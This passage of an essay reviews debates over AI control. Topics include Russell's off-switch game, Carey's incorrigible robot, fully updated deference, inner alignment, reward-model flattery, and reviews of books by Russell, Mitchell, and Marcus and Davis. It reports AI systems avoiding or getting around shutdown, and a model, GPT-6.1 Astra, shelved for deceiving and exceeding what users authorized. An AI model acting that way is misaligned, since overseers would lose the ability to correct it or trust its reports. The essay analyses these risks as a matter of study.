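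Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a machine much smarter than people might put most adults in the same category as the toddler. It would keep deferring to them only if it still considered them good judges of their own interests.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what anyone wants is useless. In simulations, adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified made the robot more willing to wait but less valuable to the person, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

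### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

The proofs assume that the robot's probabilities are sensible. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when a programmer makes a mistake. In his example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In one case out of ten, a programmer has entered a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot calculates the −50 as +54.

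The faulty machine assigns the risky action a value of at least 2 whatever the person wants, so no order to stop can change its decision. The disaster happens 5% of the time and the average loss is 2.5, more than the person could gain from the game even with perfect luck. Adding an off switch that the machine can ignore doesn't help.

Carey then programs the machine to obey the switch unconditionally. This makes the game worth 0.9 to the person, but only if the machine can't get around the switch, because the faulty machine will do so if it can. He concludes that a shutdown button shouldn't depend on the designers having got everything else right, since it is for when everything else has failed.

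Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a different problem in *Problem of fully updated deference*. A machine defers because a person has information it lacks, and that reason disappears as the machine learns. A machine that predicts this may avoid being switched off now, learn what it needs from people and then act without them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed the gap in their own game, where the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information.

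Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with a machine that considers only three possibilities for what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. The machine could let her press the switch, or it could stop her, find out that she prefers red, and cover the universe in red paperclips.

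Russell answers that no designer should build a machine that considers only three possibilities. A machine should never assign zero probability to any possible preference, so that enough evidence can always lead it to the true one. In a reply that Alexander published, Russell added that a machine whose idea of human preferences was off by 0.1% could still give people at least 99.9% of what they wanted, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can be long before it is certain. He thought every learning rule anyone knew how to write would leave the machine far from human values at that point.

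Alexander thought the disagreement came down to whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. Shah pointed out that if the machine's model is correct, it is fairly harmless for the machine to defer less over time, because by then it has learned that people don't want to die. He added that Russell's rule doesn't address errors in the machine's theory of how preferences produce behavior. The machine needs such a theory, and if the theory is wrong, more evidence can make the machine more confident in the wrong answer.

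The rule also requires calculating probabilities over all possible worlds and all possible values, which Carey called intractable. Russell suggested starting with simple hypotheses and adding more when they explain people's behavior badly. Shah thought this could work in principle but might take too much computation, and wasn't sure how it would handle preferences that change over time. Russell wanted more research on both problems. His proposal was a research program, and the off-switch theorem alone does not show that a real machine built on that proposal would be safe.

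### Goals that come out of training

Shah mainly disagreed with the book about how powerful AI would arrive. He could imagine learning alone producing it, without the breakthroughs Russell listed. This has turned out to be a good guess, at least for language.

When a machine learns its behavior, choosing the right objective is only part of the job. Shah mentioned the inner alignment problem, which is that a system can learn to pursue something other than the objective its designers used in training. Mitchell's example of the animal detector that relied on blurred backgrounds is a simple case. A more capable system could similarly learn a different goal from the intended one, and behave well until it met a situation in which the two goals required different actions.

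Some researchers have since gone further, arguing that a reward need not become a system's goal. Training with rewards may produce a system that pursues them, or just a collection of habits that happened to earn them. This weakens Russell's argument about the coffee robot, which assumes that the machine pursues the objective people give it. It is also a problem for his remedy, because training a machine on human preferences would not guarantee that it would aim to satisfy them.

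Companies now train chatbots partly on human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Engineers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these judgments, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This resembles Russell's third principle because the information about what makes an answer good comes from what people do, not from a written definition.

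Training a chatbot with a reward model departs from Russell's other two principles. The score measures what raters are likely to approve of, which can differ from what is good for them, so a chatbot may learn to flatter. Once the reward model is finished, the chatbot trains against its score much as it would against any fixed objective. A chatbot may ask what someone means, but usually because training rewarded such questions, not because it calculates the value of an answer as the robot in the off-switch game does. Companies also reward models for passing software tests or getting the right answer in mathematics, which is Russell's standard model almost unchanged.

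Alexander saw no natural place in this kind of training for the uncertainty Russell proposed. Russell objected that this was true only of systems based purely on deep learning, and that future AI might combine deep learning with more programmable methods.

### Assistance games since 2025

For years, most assistance games were simple, typically with ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) built one with about 10^400 possible goals, using methods derived from game-playing programs.

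That number is a partial answer to Carey's complaint about intractability, because a machine evidently doesn't have to consider each goal separately. But the researchers chose goals with a common structure, and the person's real goal is always one of them. Nobody can guarantee this for human preferences in general, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the designers leave out the real goal.

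*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026) notes that methods like Laidlaw's do well in practice, but that no one had an algorithm that provably learns to play assistance games optimally. Finding the best joint strategy is intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing, so the paper proposes learning methods for a narrower class, communication games.

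*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit on what a machine can learn about a person's goal by watching her. Suppose she can walk to a coffee machine or a kettle. If she wants coffee, only the coffee machine makes sense, but if she just wants a hot drink, both are equally good. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing her walk to the coffee machine raises the probability that she wants coffee only to two-thirds, however rational she is. The proposed remedy is for the person to choose actions that reveal her goal and for the machine to interpret them with that in mind. Under certain conditions, one round of this reasoning is enough to find a best strategy for the whole game. The remedy depends on people being willing and able to teach the machine.

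### GPT-6.1 Astra

None of the leading chatbots is a player in an assistance game of this kind, so evidence about them is more relevant to Russell's warning than to his remedy. In some experiments, AI models have resisted being shut down.

A commercial example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026 but canceled in September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations of staying within what users had authorized and reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking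 back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

A machine that followed Russell's principles would check back when it was unsure what someone wanted, and GPT-6.1 Astra too often did not. This fell short of the loss of control he feared. OpenAI found the problem and withheld the model, and these reports do not mention any resistance to shutdown. Russell had hoped the market would help, because people would pay for an assistant that learned their preferences. But they will also pay for one that works for hours without asking them anything, which gives companies a reason to train models to ask less.

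## October 2019 to 2026: the reviews and the authors' dispute over common sense

Most reviewers in 2019 liked Russell's book. Ian Sample of *The Guardian* found it convincing and called it the year's most important book on AI. Richard Waters of the *Financial Times* admired its "bracing intellectual rigour". John Gilbey, who reviewed it for *Times Higher Education*, noticed that in the last chapter Russell looks for safety outside mathematics. Russell warns there that people could depend on machines so heavily that they lose their autonomy, as in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", and he thinks the remedy is likely to be cultural.

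David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, was much harsher in *Nature*. According to the extracts on the review site Book Marks, he praised Russell's treatment of the ways people already misuse AI but was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. He also found Russell's account of intelligence inconsistent, because Russell defined it as skill in choosing means to an end and then half admitted there was more to it. Leslie thought the real control problem was reining in the developers who believed in that definition.

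Dihal had a milder version of the same complaint. She thought too many people were writing about superintelligence when algorithms were already treating people unjustly. Russell ends his chapter on the AI debate with a joke by Scott Alexander, in which the skeptics and the believers both want a couple of bright people to start work on the problem without any panic. Dihal could agree to having a few bright people work on it, as long as the emphasis was on "a few".

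Alexander also reviewed the book, in *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, and said that Russell had somehow made the risk from superintelligence sound normal. Bostrom had written an openly weird book about machines that convert the Earth into computers, whereas Russell wrote about a household robot named Robbie that runs errands for Harriet. Alexander could imagine his mother nodding along. He thought Russell made the risk sound normal by starting with problems readers already worried about, such as faked videos and biased algorithms, and then saying that future AI would have the same problems.

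But Alexander also thought Russell exaggerated these present-day harms. For example, he cited research in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism. So he disagreed with Leslie about which part of the book was good. On his reading, the material that made the book persuasive to ordinary readers was also its least reliable.

### Reassured by Mitchell, unsure about the reboot

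Most reviewers of Mitchell's book found it reassuring. *The New Yorker* called her view "a reassuring one", as quoted by the bookseller City Lights, and *Publishers Weekly* thought the book should calm lay readers' fears. In "Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature", her review for *The Christian Science Monitor*, Barbara Spindel wrote that many readers would be glad to hear they would not soon be bowing to computers.

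Spindel then found it odd that Mitchell ends the book by siding with the researchers who are trying to give machines common sense and the ability to make analogies. The absence of these abilities had been reassuring, and Spindel doubted that everyone would want to help machines acquire them. This is a fair point, because if Mitchell's only comfort is that machines lack common sense, it will last only until researchers like her succeed.

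The most enthusiastic review was *Ten Years Away*, published by *Skeptic* magazine, in which Kassan, a fellow skeptic, called Mitchell's book the most intelligent on the subject. He repeated one of her tests with a photograph of a soldier's homecoming that showed a dog, a suitcase and a welcome balloon, and Google's image search found the dog.

Kassan also quotes Mitchell's prediction that it was extremely unlikely machines could ever match people at translation and reading comprehension by learning only from online data, with essentially no real understanding of language. Language models have since reached that level in the major languages, mostly by training on online text. Her prediction holds only if the models have some real understanding, which is more than she meant to concede in 2019.

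A reviewer for the Russell Kirk Center called Marcus and Davis's *Rebooting AI* clear and brilliantly argued. The machine-learning researchers who reviewed it on their own blogs generally accepted its list of AI failures but were disappointed by what followed.

Kyunghyun Cho knew both authors and, like Davis, worked at New York University. In *a short note on “Rebooting AI” by Marcus & Davis*, he sorted the book's examples into two groups. Machine-learning researchers had found and published most of the failures and were already trying to fix them. Marcus and Davis had found the rest by trying out products by hand, and Cho disliked building a scientific argument on a few selected cases. He also found too many phrases like "seems to" and "will need to" where the book said what AI required. He could find no clear plan for rebooting AI in the book, or even a way to check whether such a plan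 would work. Cho said he would recommend the book to his parents but not to other researchers.

In *Reviewing Rebooting AI*, Piekniewski was more sympathetic to the attack on deep learning but just as unimpressed by the plan, which he did not think anyone could carry out. He accepted that combining neural networks with explicit symbols was sensible for a company with a narrow problem, but he doubted that it would lead to real intelligence. He thought that most common sense lies below the level of language. People know how cloth moves in the wind and how light reflects from a surface, but nobody could write all of that down. He wanted machines to learn it by predicting their next sensory input.

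Piekniewski was right that training by prediction would be very productive, though the companies that succeeded with it predicted text, which he considered the wrong material. He was wrong to think that ever larger computers were already bringing diminishing returns.

Two critics reviewed the books in pairs. Philip Ball reviewed Mitchell alongside Marcus and Davis for Prospect, and used her survey of the field to judge their plan. He found their suggestions sound but not especially iconoclastic, since companies such as IBM were already exploring many of them. He read both books as warning that the danger lay in people using inadequate systems without thinking, and had little to do with robots taking over. Ball himself questioned whether "human-level" intelligence means anything unless the machine is conscious.

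Matthew Hutson reviewed Russell and Mitchell together in *The Wall Street Journal*. He enjoyed Russell's discussion of the philosophy of preferences, including whether a person is a single self with coherent desires. This question matters for Russell's remedy, because a machine can learn what someone wants only if there is some fact about what they want.

James McConnachie of *The Times* shared Ball's interest in consciousness and complained that Russell had avoided it. Russell had said that no behavior requires consciousness. His argument about the off switch needs only a machine that compares plans, so it would hold even if the machine felt nothing.

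### Would a dangerous machine know better?

Mitchell also responded to Russell in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, published in *The New York Times* on October 31, 2019. She discussed his example of a superintelligent system whose job is to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and which decides to do so by eliminating the human population. She objected that this machine was supposed to surpass people in general wisdom and social skills while lacking the common sense of an ordinary person, a combination she thought was probably impossible.

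Mitchell started from the claim that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and perhaps even the biases that people usually regard as defects. If this is true of all general intelligence, engineers can't build the intelligence separately and then insert an objective. A machine's objectives would develop along with the rest of its mind, as it lived among people and absorbed their culture. By the time it was intelligent enough to be dangerous, its values and social judgment would restrain it. Mitchell admitted that she could not prove this.

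Mitchell supported her argument with a passage from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in which Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". He reasoned that brain cells carry out elaborate calculations, but people can't use their own neurons to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking machine might be equally cut off from its own circuits. Mitchell concluded that Russell and Bostrom were not justified in assuming a mind with human flexibility and a computer's speed and precision.

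Hofstadter was right in a way. Early chatbots ran on chips that did trillions of exact calculations a second, yet they still got long multiplications wrong. But a chatbot can now write and run a short program to do the calculation, faster than a person could with a calculator. So the combination Mitchell doubted exists, at least for arithmetic.

Marcus and Davis had made a related claim in their September op-ed about Bostrom's story of a powerful machine that is told to make paper clips, doesn't know when to stop, and turns the whole world into them, people included. They thought such stories came from imagining the mindless systems of 2019 with more power. They argued that a machine that can only calculate correlations has no concept of harm. If a machine understood time, space and causality, it could have that concept, and engineers could then program it to obey a general rule such as Isaac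 Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction.

This is a more modest claim than Mitchell's. She expected the values to come with intelligence, while Marcus and Davis expected only that an intelligent machine could understand an instruction to be good. Someone would still have to give the instruction and make the machine follow it. Asimov's stories are about robots that misconstrue his laws, as Mitchell mentions at the start of her op-ed. The clause about inaction is awkward even when a robot understands it, since it seems to require the robot to stop people from smoking or climbing mountains.

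Leslie made this argument most bluntly. Russell had described a machine that asphyxiates humanity to remove acid from the oceans, and Leslie struggled to see any intelligence in such a machine.

Russell had an answer in print before Mitchell's op-ed appeared, because other people had already made the objection. His answer rested on the orthogonality thesis, which he traced to the 18th-century philosopher David Hume. A self-driving car will go to whatever address its passenger enters, and it won't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as it gets better at driving. Likewise, the same reinforcement learning algorithm works with any reward. Russell thought engineers took the thesis for granted in their daily work.

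In his reply to Brooks, he adds that if the best plan for reaching a goal causes problems for people, as Brooks had assumed, then the goal must leave out something people care about. The machine pursues only the goal, so it has no reason to change the plan, however well it understands the harm.

Russell also had a reply to critics who, like Leslie, would refuse to call such a machine intelligent. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell noted that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. That does not protect chimpanzees, who survive because people allow it. A machine could likewise fall short in some respect that Leslie considers essential to intelligence and still be able to defeat everyone.

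Russell is right that a machine could know what people want without being motivated to help them, because the same is true of some people. A good con artist understands what his victim wants and uses that knowledge to rob him. To rule out Russell's machine, Mitchell would need to show that general intelligence always brings enough concern for others to prevent a catastrophe, and human history doesn't suggest that it does.

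But the orthogonality thesis is only the claim that any level of intelligence could in principle go with any goal. It doesn't tell us how often real training would produce dangerous combinations. The car is a convenient example because its engineers keep the destination separate from the driving skill, whereas a chatbot's goal isn't set separately from its abilities. Its knowledge and tendencies come from the same training, largely on human writing, which is at least a little like the immersion in human culture that Mitchell described. Russell did not show that a system would acquire the knowledge without the values.

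Any leading chatbot can now explain why a person who asks for less carbon dioxide does not want people killed to achieve it. Marcus, Davis and Mitchell were therefore right that a capable machine would probably not misunderstand the request. How it would act on that understanding is a separate question. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed what users had authorized is a small sign that better abilities do not guarantee better conduct.

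### Two debates and a letter

Russell and Mitchell debated on a podcast in February 2021, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) announced. Russell defended the motion, which was also the title of the episode, Munk Debates' *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*. The Computing Community Consortium, on whose council Mitchell sat, published excerpts. Russell wanted a new foundation for AI and did not know how long it would take to build or how much time was left. Mitchell replied that seven decades of research had shown AI to be much harder than anyone expected. She was more worried about surveillance, racial and gender bias, and companies deploying untrustworthy systems.

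Russell and Mitchell spent much of the hour on the word "intelligence". Mitchell said that if a machine burned up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task, it would be a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent. The essay *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* argues that Russell meant the power to steer the future toward a wide variety of goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful and responsive, as a dog or a horse can be. On this view, they had no real disagreement about whether powerful machines might be dangerous.

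That is too generous, because Mitchell was also making a claim about the world, that nobody could build the first thing without getting the second. A reader commenting below the essay pointed out the weak point of that claim. A machine might distinguish what people say from what they mean when it follows instructions, but never apply the distinction to its own basic goals. Similarly, people often discover that their parents wanted them to want something else, without changing what they want.

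In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Russell and Marcus signed it. Signing was consistent with what Marcus and Davis had written in 2019, that society should either restrict what deep learning systems were allowed to do or build a different kind of system, and that anything else was too risky.

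Mitchell took the other side that June. Before a sold-out hall in Toronto, she and LeCun argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* records that their opponents were Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, who ran the institute behind the letter.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives a swing of three points against it, so LeCun and Mitchell won under the organizers' rules, although close to two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* puts the swing at four points. According to a notice from Munk Debates (2023), only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but a net swing can't show that, since people who switched in opposite directions cancel out. The vote measured the opinions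 of people who had bought tickets to a debate about AI.

### Many decades, if not centuries

The authors' positions have changed less than the technology has. In October 2025 Russell signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Marcus argued in *The New York Times* that September that superintelligence was not imminent, while continuing to call for regulation of existing AI. Mitchell's June 2026 essay on jagged intelligence is again mostly about the unreliability of systems people already use.

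Mitchell was the most specific about timing. In November 2018 she wrote that she had seen predictions of imminent human-level AI fail for decades and was certain the latest ones would fail too. Andrew Gelman (2018) used the remark as the title of a blog post. In her reply to Russell a year later, Mitchell said that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries".

Some of the people building AI now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. In November 2026, DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, according to Digg. Forecasters outside the companies are much more cautious. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming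 it does so this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction.

These are different milestones, and 2050 is 31 years after Mitchell's op-ed, so the lower end of her range is not absurd by the outside panel's standards. But the outsiders' record is poor. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.
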